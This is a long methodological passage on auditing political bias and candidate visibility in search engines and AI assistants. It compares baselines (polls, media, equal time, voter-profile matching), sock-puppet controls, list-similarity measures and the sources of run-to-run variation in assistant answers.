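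Polls fix both problems, and they help show who has a chance of winning, which many voters want to know. The main objection is that an assistant can influence the polls it is judged against. If its answers make Adams better known, and Adams then rises in the polls, the baseline rises too and the assistant's treatment of Adams looks more proportionate than it was. Pollsters also rarely survey races for a judgeship or a state assembly seat. Where a poll exists, its error belongs in the third premise. In a random sample of 600 people, a candidate at 45% has a margin of error of about four points, which is a fair part of Baker's ten-point deficit.

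Broadcasting regulators have had to choose among these standards for decades. The United States uses equality for candidates' airtime. Under Section 315 of the Communications Act, a station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer equal opportunities to every other legally qualified candidate for the same office. When Kamala Harris appeared on *Saturday Night Live* just before the 2024 election, NBC gave Donald Trump free time the next day.

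The equal-time rule does not cover news. In 1959 the Federal Communications Commission decided that Lar Daly, a fringe candidate for mayor of Chicago, was entitled to airtime because newscasts had shown the incumbent going about his duties. Congress responded that year by exempting newscasts, news interviews and similar programmes.

Britain applies something closer to proportionality. Its regulator, Ofcom, requires broadcasters to give parties and independent candidates "due weight" during an election period, taking account of past electoral support, current support or both. Ofcom's guidance puts more weight on actual votes than on opinion polls. France has used both standards within a single presidential campaign. Broadcasters first divide speaking time according to how representative the candidates are and how much they contribute to the debate, and then give all candidates equal time during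 the official campaign in the two weeks before the first round.

An assistant's answer is more like a newscast than free airtime because the candidate doesn't control what it says, which weakens the case for requiring equal space, even by American standards. But a reply to "who is running?" is closer to a ballot paper, which should include candidates even if they are behind in the polls.

### Media coverage, user demand and other engines

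A media baseline helps auditors find where an imbalance comes from. If Adams has 55% of news mentions and 50% of an assistant's, the assistant has probably not added to Adams's advantage, and a reformer might do better to focus on the newspapers. The objection is that this treats the newspapers' choices as neutral, when journalists may cover Adams for being outrageous or for owning a newspaper. The baseline also depends on which outlets the auditor includes and whether the auditor counts mentions in whole articles or only in headlines.

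User demand can serve as a baseline because people use these products to find what they are looking for. If twice as many look for Adams as for Baker, an unequal result may be good service. But people look up names they have already seen, and some will have seen those names in earlier results. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, raise this circularity as a reason their findings are hard to explain. Demand is also a weak justification for unequal results when the question is neutral. Somebody who asks which parties are standing has not expressed more interest in one of them, whatever other users have typed.

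The oldest of these approaches compares engines with each other. Damião and colleagues trace it to Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi, who in 2002 pooled the results of several search engines and treated departures from the average as bias. With this approach, the auditor does not have to decide how much visibility each candidate deserves, and because every engine gets the same questions at the same time, a surge in the news affects them all.

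The drawback of comparing each engine with the average is that it hides any lean they share. In figures that Damião and colleagues collected before the 2024 European Parliament election, radical-right parties received about 48% of the party mentions in Google's results, 49% in Bing's, 57% in DuckDuckGo's and 63% in Yahoo's. The average is 54%, so by this method Google was biased against the radical right by six points. Yet its 48% was far above those parties' shares of seats, poll support and news coverage.

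### An audit with several baselines

Damião and colleagues compared the same results with several baselines, so their study is the most useful for seeing how much the choice of baseline matters. They audited four search engines and two assistants, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, in the week before the June 2024 European Parliament election and again before the US presidential election that November.

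Their sock puppets were automated Firefox browsers that typed at a human pace and scrolled through the results. Each connected through a residential proxy, which routes traffic through a home internet connection so that it looks like an ordinary local visitor's. The researchers ran five browsers in each of Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal, which they chose for their different languages and party systems. In the United States they used 15 counties, eight leaning Democratic and seven Republican. (For the assistants, they mostly varied the language or used fewer locations.) All the browsers sent each query at the same time and started afresh for the next one.

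The queries avoided naming parties or politicians. Search engines got short ones such as "european parliament parties", and assistants got fuller questions such as "What is the best European party?" This produced about 4,360 pages of search results.

GPT-4o then extracted the parties and politicians, from headlines and web addresses in the search results and from the full text of the assistants' answers. The researchers checked all the unique European results by hand. They sorted the parties into five groups, from radical left to radical right, mainly using a survey of political scientists. For each group ℓ in each country c, they subtracted the expected share E from the observed share of mentions P:

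Diff = P(c,ℓ) − E(c,ℓ)

For Europe, the researchers based the expected shares on the seats each group held after the 2019 election, the seats that polls projected for 2024, and about 21,500 news items from popular outlets. They also tested an equal share of one fifth for each group. The table below lists the gaps for the radical right in percentage points, with the expected shares in the second column derived by subtraction from the published figures.

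| Baseline | Expected share | Google | ChatGPT | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fifths | 20% | +27.8 | +13.3 | +3.1 |
| 2019 seats | 16% | +31.8 | +17.3 | +7.0 |
| Polls | 23% | +24.5 | +10.0 | −0.3 |
| Media | 31% | +16.8 | +2.3 | −7.9 |

The paper's main text puts Google's excess over the polls at 30 points, while its detailed results give the 24.5 shown here. The smaller figure is probably right, because it implies the same expected share as the ChatGPT and Copilot comparisons. The main text and detailed results agree on the excess over 2019 seats (about 32 points) and over media coverage (about 17 points).

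Google over-mentioned the radical right on every baseline, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which one a reader thinks is fair. However, its excess over the three external baselines is no longer statistically significant when each query counts as one observation. ChatGPT over-mentioned the radical right compared with past results and polls, though the gap with polls could be due to chance, and was almost level with the media. Whether it favoured these parties therefore depends on whether one thinks an assistant should correct for the press. Copilot mentioned them about as often as the polls would suggest and less often than the media did.

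Radical-right parties had also become more popular since 2019. Their expected share was 16% based on the old seats and 23% based on the polls, so this growth accounts for about seven points of their excess over past results.

Both assistants also gave the Greens more attention than expected. Copilot's excess was 18 points against polls and 17 against media coverage, its largest for any party in this test. ChatGPT's was about 11 and 10.

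Another baseline, which the researchers did not use, changes how ChatGPT's results can be interpreted. One of the four European questions was "What are the European Parliament parties?" At the time the parliament had seven political groups, and a complete answer would name each of them once. Two of the seven count as radical right in this study, two as mainstream right, and one each as Green, mainstream left and radical left. An even-handed list would therefore give the radical right two sevenths of the mentions, or 29%, which is more than its share of seats, its share in the polls, or an equal fifth.

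ChatGPT's observed share for the radical right was 33%. Its shares for the mainstream right (29%) and mainstream left (14%) are also close to those of a complete list, but its share for the radical left is 4% instead of 14%. The comparison is rough, since the other three questions didn't ask for a list and many answers also named national parties. Still, it suggests that ChatGPT's apparent preference for the radical right is due in good part to how the researchers grouped the parties, and that the radical left's low share deserves more attention than it got.

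#### The American results

In the United States, the two main parties received similar numbers of mentions everywhere, as one would expect when most articles about one candidate also name the other. The researchers therefore also asked about issues. They classed an issue as Republican if a larger percentage of Republican than of Democratic voters told pollsters it was important, and as Democratic if the reverse was true.

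On Google, 83% of the issue mentions concerned issues that mattered more to Republicans. The other search engines were more balanced, and ChatGPT's mentions were closer to the importance that voters in general attached to each issue. Google's figure is partly due to the economy, which counts as a Republican issue under this rule even though Democrats care about it too. Without the economy, the figure fell to 62%, which still leans Republican. This baseline needs careful handling because the classification of one topic can change the result by 21 points.

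#### How far the results reach

There were many search results, but most linked to general pages, such as official election sites. Only 7% of Bing's European results mentioned a party or politician in the headline or web address. The radical right's 49% share on Bing is therefore about half of a small number of mentions, and doesn't mean that half the results were about those parties.

The evidence on the assistants is thin. It consists of only about 205 answers for both elections together (the methods section says 174), from 2024 models that are now several generations old. It is also unclear which version of ChatGPT answered the European questions. The main text names GPT-4o, but the list of configurations gives ChatGPT-3.5 and dates the answers collected through the API to June 2025. If that date is correct, many of ChatGPT's answers came a year after the election, so polls from the week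 before it are an odd standard for them.

Damião and colleagues did not measure tone, an omission that matters most for headlines. In May 2024 Maximilian Krah, the lead candidate of the German radical-right party AfD, stopped campaigning after saying that not all members of the SS were criminals. A headline about this counts as visibility for the radical right. The researchers argue that visibility can influence votes regardless of tone, and that a sentiment analysis could miss an asymmetry this large. Both points are reasonable, but the result is still about attention. It doesn't conflict with the many studies that found language models lean left, because those mostly asked models for opinions.

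### Matching a voter's stated views

When a voter states some views and asks which party fits them, the baseline is the party that best matches those views, regardless of polls or media coverage. A voter who agrees with a small party on everything should hear about that party. An auditor can check each sock puppet's answer against this baseline individually.

The Dutch data protection authority used this design before the national election of October 29, 2025. *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) describes how the authority compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that ask voters about a series of issues and show which parties agree with them most. News reports differ on the number of invented voters. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) gives 200 typical profiles for each party in parliament, while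 *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (Al Jazeera, 2025) gives 1,500 altogether and adds that the chatbots had to name the three best matches.

In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots ranked either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the shares as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. If the watchdog spread its profiles evenly over the 15 parties that had won seats in 2023, a chatbot that matched every profile to the right party would have ranked one of these two first in about 13% of cases.

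These two parties led the polls and so had a chance of power, but that explains only part of why the chatbots steered voters towards them. In the election, the two together won 46 of the 150 seats, or 31%. D66, which the chatbots seldom put first, won the most votes.

The authority's project manager, Joost van der Burgt, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side had "sucked up all the votes" in its corner, perhaps because a large party is a safe choice for a system that predicts likely text. The chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, which doesn't fit this explanation well because JA21 is a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage.

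The usual objection to a matched-profile baseline is that somebody has to decide what counts as a match. StemWijzer and Kieskompas choose the issues, judge where each party stands and add up the agreements, and another website could reasonably do all this differently. The objection applies much less to the strongest Dutch finding, that the chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA), the farmers' party BBB, SGP or DENK first, even when the profile matched one of those parties exactly. No sensible way of weighing the issues would rank other parties above an exact match so consistently.

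The same regulator warned before the March 2026 municipal elections that chatbots ignore local parties, according to NL Times. A national poll or national news archive would not help detect this, because local parties hardly appear in either.

#### Gemini and German voters

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) used real voters instead of invented ones, drawing on a post-election survey of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on each of three issues (taxes and social services, immigration, and climate against economic growth) and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash these answers in tables of 20 people, without their age, class or party, and asked it to name the party each person should vote for.

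The baseline was a proximity model, which recommends the party closest to the voter. For party j, the match between a voter and the party is:

Match(j) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, wᵢ is how important the voter finds it, and zᵢⱼ is the party's position, which Atkinson and Saproza took from a survey of experts. A perfect match scores zero.

Suppose a voter is at 9 on immigration, 5 on taxes and 6 on climate, and rates the importance of these issues at 5, 2 and 3. Party P stands at 8 on all three issues, and party Q stands at 10, 6 and 10. P is one point away from the voter on immigration, three on taxes and two on climate, so its score is −(5×1 + 2×3 + 3×2) = −17. Q's score is −(5×1 + 2×1 + 3×4) = −19, so the model recommends P. If the voter had rated climate's importance at 1 instead of 3, P would score −13 and Q −11, and the recommendation would switch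 to Q.

Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of the respondents, about 1.5 times as many as the proximity model's 19% (20% in the paper's conclusion). It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to 2%, compared with the model's 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the model had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini usually chose a party on the same side of politics as the model's match, but not the same party.

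Past votes are a less suitable baseline. Just under 15% of the respondents said they had voted for the AfD, which would make Gemini's rate about twice the expected one. But the AfD won 20.8% of the vote in the election, and people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they supported it. Gemini's rate exceeds all these figures, but the size of the gap depends on the baseline.

Chance is not a good explanation either. When Atkinson and Saproza repeated the whole test, 85% of the respondents got the same party as before, and the totals for each party were almost identical. The repeat also helps interpret Gemini's agreement with the proximity model, which was just under 70%. Since only 85% of Gemini's recommendations stayed the same, they could hardly have matched the model's much more than 85% of the time.

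The gap is harder to interpret. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or that Gemini may place the CDU/CSU closer to the centre on immigration than the experts do. Another possibility is that Gemini doesn't match voters to the nearest party. Some political scientists think that voters prefer the party that takes their side most firmly, even if another party is closer to them, a view known as directional theory. For a voter at 8 on immigration, where 6 is the middle of the scale, the proximity model favours a party at 8 over one at 11, while directional theory favours the party at 11. If Gemini works like that, it will match many voters who are moderately opposed to immigration with the AfD.

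That would be a disagreement about how to choose a party rather than a preference for one. The distinction may matter little to the CDU/CSU, and users cannot tell which rule Gemini applied.

By the proximity model's standard, Gemini's advice often improved on respondents' own votes. For just over half of them, it named a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had voted for, and for about 12% it named one further away. The gains were largest among people with little formal education or interest in politics. So the same recommendations can bring most voters closer to their stated preferences and still heavily favour one party overall. People also choose parties for reasons beyond these three issues, including trust in the leaders.

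The share of recommendations a party receives also depends on who is asking. In the Dutch test, a perfect matcher would have recommended every party equally often if the profiles were evenly spread. In the German test, it would have recommended the AfD to the 19% of respondents who were closest to it. If an auditor reports that an assistant recommended a party 29% of the time, that figure is hard to interpret without a description of the profiles.

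### Comparing sock puppets with each other

An auditor can sometimes avoid deciding how much visibility each candidate deserves. Suppose two sock puppets differ only in their location, and over many answers Baker gets 40% of the mentions in one place and 20% in the other. The auditor can conclude that location changed the answers. The auditor still has to argue that location shouldn't matter for that question, but this is usually much easier to defend than a set of expected shares. As with comparisons between search engines, this method misses any lean that is the same for both sock puppets.

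## How search audits isolate a cause with duplicate accounts

Two sock puppets that differ only in location can get different search results even when location has no effect. The search engine may have indexed a new article between the two queries, or the queries may have reached different data centres. To attribute a difference to location, an auditor needs to know how much the results would have differed anyway.

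In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) worked out how to measure which facts about a user change the results of a search, an effect known as personalisation. Their article extends Hannak and colleagues' 2013 conference paper of the same title from Google to Bing and DuckDuckGo, a search engine whose makers promise not to personalise.

In the basic experiment, the researchers created accounts that differed in one feature, such as the user's stated age, had each account run the same 120 queries every day, and compared the results. Most of the work went into ruling out other causes of any difference in the results.

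### Six controls

The first control was to use the ordinary search page instead of an API. Earlier research had shown that search engines' APIs sometimes return different results from their websites, so an API audit might have measured results that users never see.

Second, all the accounts sent each query at the same moment. Search engines update their indexes constantly, so a query about a candidate can return different links an hour later. Synchronising the queries exposes every account to the same changes.

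Large search engines also run on many data centres, whose copies of the index may not match. A browser normally looks up the search engine's address and may reach a different data centre each time. The researchers bypassed the lookup and sent every query to one fixed address.

An earlier query can also change the results of a later one, which Hannák and colleagues call the carry-over effect. From a Boston address, they searched Google for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain. The results included the shop in Boston, but also a page about whether Hawaii has one. To measure how long this lasts, they opened two browsers. One searched for "test", waited, and then searched for "touring". The other searched only for "touring". When the wait was under ten minutes, the two pages shared only seven links in ten on average, because the first browser also got pages about the Turing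 test. After ten minutes the effect disappeared, so the researchers left 11 minutes between queries. At that pace, 120 queries take 22 hours. Bing and DuckDuckGo showed no carry-over, but the researchers used the same wait for all three. In an election audit, a search for one candidate could add links about that candidate to the results for the next.

Search engines infer a user's location from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Unless they were testing the effect of location, the researchers sent all queries from one block of 256 neighbouring addresses, so that any local results would be for the same place.

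These five controls can't remove every unwanted difference. For example, search companies run A/B tests on some of their users, and an outsider can't opt out. The sixth control measures the differences that remain. The researchers set up two accounts with the same settings and behaviour. The experiment on gender used four accounts: one male, one "other" and two female. Any differences between the two female accounts' results must be noise, and their average size is the noise floor.

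### Comparing two lists of links

Suppose two puppets search for the race between Adams and Baker, and each gets five links.

| Rank | First puppet | Second puppet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wikipedia | Adams's site |
| 2 | Election office | Wikipedia |
| 3 | Adams's site | Election office |
| 4 | Newspaper | Newspaper |
| 5 | Baker's site | TV station |

The Jaccard index measures how far two lists contain the same links, regardless of order. It is the number of links that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either:

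J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here the lists share four of six links, so J is 4/6, or 0.67. J is 1 when the lists contain the same links and 0 when they share none.

Kendall's tau measures order. It takes every possible pair of links and checks whether both lists rank the pair the same way round. If C pairs agree, D pairs disagree and there are n links, then:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Only links in both lists have two ranks, so n is 4 in this example, which makes six pairs. Two pairs are ordered differently, because Wikipedia and the election office are above Adams's site in the first list and below it in the second. The other four pairs are in the same order. Tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. It would be 1 if all six pairs were in the same order and −1 if all six were reversed.

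Both measures give a change at the top of the page no more weight than one at the bottom, although people click mostly on the top results. For this reason Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, used rank-biased overlap (RBO):

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) · A(d), summed over every depth d = 1, 2, 3, …

A(d) is the fraction of the top d links that the two lists share. In the example, it is 0 for the top link alone, 1/2 for the top two, 1 for the top three and top four, and 4/5 for all five. The auditor chooses p, between 0 and 1, and a smaller p gives the top of the list more weight. Robertson and colleagues set p at 0.938, which gave the first 13 results 80.4% of the weight, to match those results' share of clicks.

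None of these measures shows which candidate gained. In the example, Adams's site rises to the top and Baker's disappears. If the two sites swapped places in both lists, Baker's would rise and Adams's would disappear, but all three values would stay the same. An auditor of political visibility can use these measures to show that the results changed, but then has to count each candidate's results to see who gained.

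### Subtracting the noise

The estimate of an effect is a difference between two differences:

effect = D(treatment, control) − D(control, duplicate)

D can be any measure of how much two lists differ, such as 1 − J or the percentage of ranks at which they show different links. If a puppet in another state differs from the control at 30% of ranks, and the control differs from its duplicate at 18%, the auditor attributes the remaining 12 percentage points to location.

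The subtraction tends to underestimate the effect because it removes links that both noise and the tested factor changed. Suppose noise changes 20% of the links and location independently changes 10%. Both change 2% of the links, so the puppets differ at 28% of ranks and the estimate is 8 points instead of 10. If noise changed 80% of the links, the estimate for the same location effect would be 2 points.

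### What changed the results

Hannák and colleagues first tested real people. They recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, who each ran 80 searches through the researchers' server. For each search, two fresh accounts ran the same query in parallel, and the difference between their results gave the noise floor. A real user's link at a given rank was more likely to differ from a fresh account's than the fresh accounts' links were to differ from each other, by an average of 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. Many of the most personalised Google queries were names of shops, for which people got nearby branches, but the list also included "human rights". On Bing it included "tax cuts", "abortion" and "obama".

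Encryption may account for some of the 11.7 points in the Google figure, a problem the Bing figure doesn't have. Google rejected encrypted searches that came through the researchers' server, so the real users searched without encryption while the fresh accounts searched with it. In a pilot, two identical browsers with encryption got almost exactly the same links (J = 0.998) in a slightly different order (τ = 0.88). Between a browser with encryption and one without, the figures were 0.95 and 0.79. The researchers concluded that encryption mattered less than noise, but this is true only of the order of the links. For which links appeared, noise accounts for a difference of 0.002 and encryption for nearly 0.05. However, Google also disabled some personalisation for unencrypted searches, which would have lowered the figure.

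Real users differ in too many ways to show which feature matters, so the researchers then built their own accounts. They varied the browser, operating system, age, gender, login status and IP address, one at a time, and repeated the queries daily for 30 days. They had other accounts search, click or browse like members of particular demographic groups, based on data about which websites each group visits.

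Only being logged in and the IP address had effects beyond the noise. Logging in to Google changed the order of the links but not which links appeared. Location changed the links themselves, with an average Jaccard index of 0.91 between states on Google and 0.87 on Bing. For pages of ten links, 0.91 amounts to roughly one replacement on every second page. (Kliman-Silver and colleagues later studied location in more detail, on mobile search.)

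A user's history had no measurable effect, even in a test designed to provoke one. Ten accounts, each assigned a news site such as foxnews.com, ran news queries 24 times a day and clicked on their site whenever it appeared in the top ten. After 30 days, the sites ranked almost exactly where they did for an account that never clicked. Hannák and colleagues don't conclude that search engines ignored history, because their method can detect personalisation but can't rule it out. They may not have tried the features or queries that trigger it. The experiments date from 2012 and 2013, so they are better evidence for the method than for how Google works today.

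### Audits of candidates and elections

Robertson and colleagues studied political searches around Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. They had 187 people install a browser extension that ran up to 105 queries per person, starting from terms such as "Trump" and "republican". Each query ran simultaneously in a normal window, with the person's cookies and login, and in an incognito window, which withheld existing cookies and served as the control. The researchers defined personalisation as 1 minus the rank-biased overlap between the two windows' results. It was 19.3% higher for people logged in to a Google account. Party affiliation made no significant difference overall, though it did on most individual dates.

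This design has no noise floor because there was no second incognito window. Comparisons between groups are still valid if the noise is the same in each, but the overall level of measured personalisation includes noise. For example, measured personalisation was 37.6% higher on January 20, the day Trump took office, than on February 17. News about Trump was presumably changing by the minute that day, so two windows that loaded seconds apart might have differed without any personalisation.

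Other auditors have compared candidates instead of users. In *Search Media and Elections*, Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2019) collected Google results daily for all federal candidates in the six months before the 2018 US midterms, more than four million links. They found similar partisan trends in the results for both parties' candidates, but large differences between incumbents and challengers. Incumbents' results were more moderate and mainstream, according to Stanford News. Duplicate accounts could show that such a gap isn't noise, but they couldn't show what caused it, because nobody can create a second candidate who is identical except for holding office. Incumbents also differ from challengers in many other ways, including how much journalists have written about them.

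Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for Elected Officials*, varied both the politician and the location. From September to December 2020 they searched daily for members of the US House of Representatives from all 435 districts and Washington, DC, collecting 20.1 million pages of results. They found no significant difference in partisanship between the results for Democrats and Republicans, and searches for the same member from different places returned similar links. By contrast, politics had been the most personalised category of query in Hannák and colleagues' experiments. The findings may differ because Hannák and colleagues' political queries included topics such as "Obama Jobs Plan", or because Google changed in the intervening eight years.

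*Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) describes an audit that used the names of all 5,883 candidates in Switzerland's 2023 federal elections as queries. The researchers ran 240 sock puppets on 120 virtual machines, all with Zürich IP addresses. Simulated users make audits on this scale affordable because nobody has to recruit and pay participants, as *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (2021) points out.

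#### More than one duplicate

Running many identical puppets also gives a much better estimate of the noise. *The Matter of Chance* (2021) used simulated users to search Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, Yandex and Baidu for terms related to the 2020 US presidential primaries, such as "us elections" and "donald trump". The searches were unpersonalised, so any difference between two puppets on the same engine would be noise.

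Noise can be larger than a real effect. If two identical puppets got ten links each and shared only eight, their Jaccard index would be 8/12, or 0.67. That would be a bigger difference than Hannák and colleagues found between states, and two voters who saw it on their screens might well conclude that the search engine was personalising their results.

A single duplicate may not be enough to measure such noise. Suppose a search engine runs an A/B test that gives 10% of users an altered page of results about Trump. A control and its duplicate will be in the same group 82% of the time, and comparing them then won't reveal the test. In 9% of audits, the two controls will be in one group and the treatment puppet in the other, and the auditor will mistake the A/B test for an effect of the treatment. Repeating the query won't help if each account stays in its group.

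With 20 puppets in each condition, the auditor would probably see the altered page in both conditions. *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025) describes an audit of Google and Bing before the 2024 US elections that used 20 puppets in each location to account for randomisation. Twenty identical puppets form 190 pairs, and the average difference across those pairs estimates the noise floor far more reliably than one pair does.

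### The four premises

When auditors conclude that a particular factor changed what users see, they rely on four premises:

1. Identical puppets get nearly identical results. Otherwise noise can hide a real effect, or a chance difference can look like one. Google came close to meeting this premise in Hannák and colleagues' pilot. Assistants that write each answer afresh do not meet it.

2. The auditor can hold everything equal except the tested factor. This is harder than it sounds, because the system may classify users in ways the auditor can't see. Hannák and colleagues rented 22 machines in one Amazon data centre in Virginia, and nine of them received British links, probably because a faulty database placed their addresses in the United Kingdom. A puppet on one of those nine machines would have differed from its control by a whole country.

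3. A puppet's profile stands for real users. Thirty days of scripted clicking did not affect the results, but years of a person's searches and emails might. Robertson and colleagues found slightly more personalisation among people who regularly used more of Google's other services, which a new account can't easily imitate. If the profiles are too thin, a finding of no effect may be true only of puppets.

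4. The puppet sees what the public sees. A company that detects an automated account can block it or send it something different. Hannák and colleagues gave each account its own name and picture and opened its welcome emails, and as far as they knew, none of the accounts was flagged. Even an undetected puppet sees only the version of the product it uses, and people who search on their phones may get a different page from the one on a desktop computer.

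## Repeated sampling when identical questions get different answers

In Hannák and colleagues' pilot, two identical browsers got almost exactly the same links from Google, so a large difference between two search puppets could not be due to chance. Two identical puppets that ask an assistant the same question can get different names, in a different order, from different sources. The search method's first premise, that identical puppets get nearly identical results, therefore fails for assistants, and an auditor needs to know how much their answers vary.

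### How much repeated answers vary

Some of the best recent measurements come from marketing, because companies want to know how often assistants mention their brands. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put consumer questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity up to ten times each and compared answers given within 24 hours of each other. The average Jaccard index for the brands in two answers to the same question was 0.48 for consumer electronics, 0.46 for telecommunications and 0.33 for sporting goods. Two answers that each name five brands and share three would score 0.43.

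Time explains little of this variation. The researchers had asked the same questions daily for the previous eight weeks, and answers from consecutive days scored between 0.45 and 0.59, which made them, if anything, more alike than answers from the same day.

The rank-biased overlap of about 0.2 makes the order of the brands look less stable than it is, because Schulte and colleagues stopped the sum at the end of the shorter list. Calculated that way, two identical lists of five brands score only 0.41.

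Repeated answers to a question vary more in the pages they cite than in their content. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, asked GPT-5.4 each of 50 health questions three times. Each answer typically cited four or five web pages, but the overlap between the pages cited in two answers to the same question was only 17–18% (one shared page, or sometimes two). The overlap in medical concepts, such as diagnoses and tests, was about 62%. An election auditor who counts links to candidates' websites will probably need more repeats than one who counts candidates' names.

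Some answers vary much less when a question is repeated. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) used consumer apps to have five chatbot configurations score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. An action's two scores on the same day had opposite signs in under 1% of cases for the Claude configurations, 2.3% for Mistral's chatbot and almost 4% for Gemini.

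Vasilyev's prompt fixed both the subject and the form of the answer, so the models had little to vary. The question "Which running shoes are best?" leaves nearly everything open. Election questions probably fall somewhere in between. In a two-candidate Senate race, an assistant may name both people nearly every time and vary only their order and how much space each gets. With 61 candidates for governor, the names could change as much as the shoe brands did. Even within one subject, Schulte and colleagues found questions whose answers averaged above 0.8 and others below 0.2. An auditor should therefore run a small pilot on the actual questions before deciding how many times to repeat them.

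### Where the differences come from

The most familiar source of variation between answers to the same question is random token sampling. The model samples afresh for every answer, so the effect averages out over many repeats.

Answers can still differ when an auditor with API access sets the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the order of the additions is affected by the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service at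 that moment. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results every time. This is evidence against the common explanation that answers differ because chips finish parallel calculations in an unpredictable order. Answers can still differ when the random seed is fixed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed makes the random draws repeatable but doesn't change the arithmetic.

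Long answers give small differences more chances to matter. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 7 to 13 percentage points, compared with at most 2 for an ordinary model of the same size. (The competition has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the accuracy by more than three points.)

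In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities directly. Numerical effects changed probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 the most, and a close choice between two candidates' names would fall in that range. The researchers infer that these effects also matter at ordinary temperatures, but they probably matter very little for an audit based on repeated sampling. If the chance of naming Adams first is 59% for one request and 61% for the next, each answer is still a random draw, and the average chance is still 60%.

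Web search adds more variation. The model may write a different search query each time or not search at all. ChatGPT cited a source in only 42% of Schulte and colleagues' runs. The web pages can also change between runs. For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent questions to three AI search products at ten-minute intervals and checked whether the text of the cited pages had changed. Sielinski found that page changes weren't the main cause of the variation, because the citations kept varying while the pages stayed mostly stable.

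Search results can also affect many answers at once. If a story about Adams breaks at noon, it may change every answer that afternoon, and fifty repeats collected then will not show how the assistant answers at other times.

A product may also route a question to a different model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a user who reaches the limit on ChatGPT's Thinking mode may continue with another available model. OpenAI also notes that ChatGPT can switch models automatically for safety. An audit can trigger a switch by sending too many questions. When GPT-5.5 was current, OpenAI let Plus subscribers send 160 messages every three hours before their chats switched to a smaller model. An auditor who sent 194 questions from one account within three hours would have received the last 34 answers from the smaller model.

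Requests can be routed to a different model without the user knowing. On six days in September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 gave Vasilyev a knowledge cutoff of August 2026 instead of January, and its comments on those days were about 16% longer. On another day, it gave August at some times and January at others. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

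Unlike other sources of variation, the effect of an A/B test can't be averaged out by repeating questions from one account, because an account usually stays in its test group. Gradual releases cause the same problem. Mistral moved its users to a new interface in phases from September 14. Vasilyev's account switched on September 27, and the chatbot's scores, confidence and comment length all changed that day. A second account with identical settings might have switched a week earlier, so repeats should come from several accounts.

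### Why one duplicate fails

An assistant that names Adams first in 60% of its answers and Baker first in the rest will differ in whom it names first for 48% of pairs of identical puppets (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). With only one answer from each of two identical puppets, the auditor will measure a noise floor of either 0% or 100%.

Comparing many pairs would give the correct noise floor of 48%, but subtracting it, as search auditors did, gives the wrong estimate of the effect. If a change of location reverses the split, so that Baker comes first 60% of the time, a control and a puppet in the new location disagree in 52% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). After subtracting 48%, the auditor reports an effect of 4 points, although Adams's rate has fallen by 20 points.

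The result can be even worse. If the control names Adams first half the time and the other puppet always does, the two disagree in 50% of pairs. Two controls also disagree in 50% of pairs, so the estimated effect is zero. In general, if the control names Adams first at rate p and the treated puppet at rate q, then:

estimated effect = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

The estimate is close to the full size of the change only when p is near 0 or 1, meaning the control gives nearly the same answer every time. The subtraction worked for search engines because their results were nearly this consistent.

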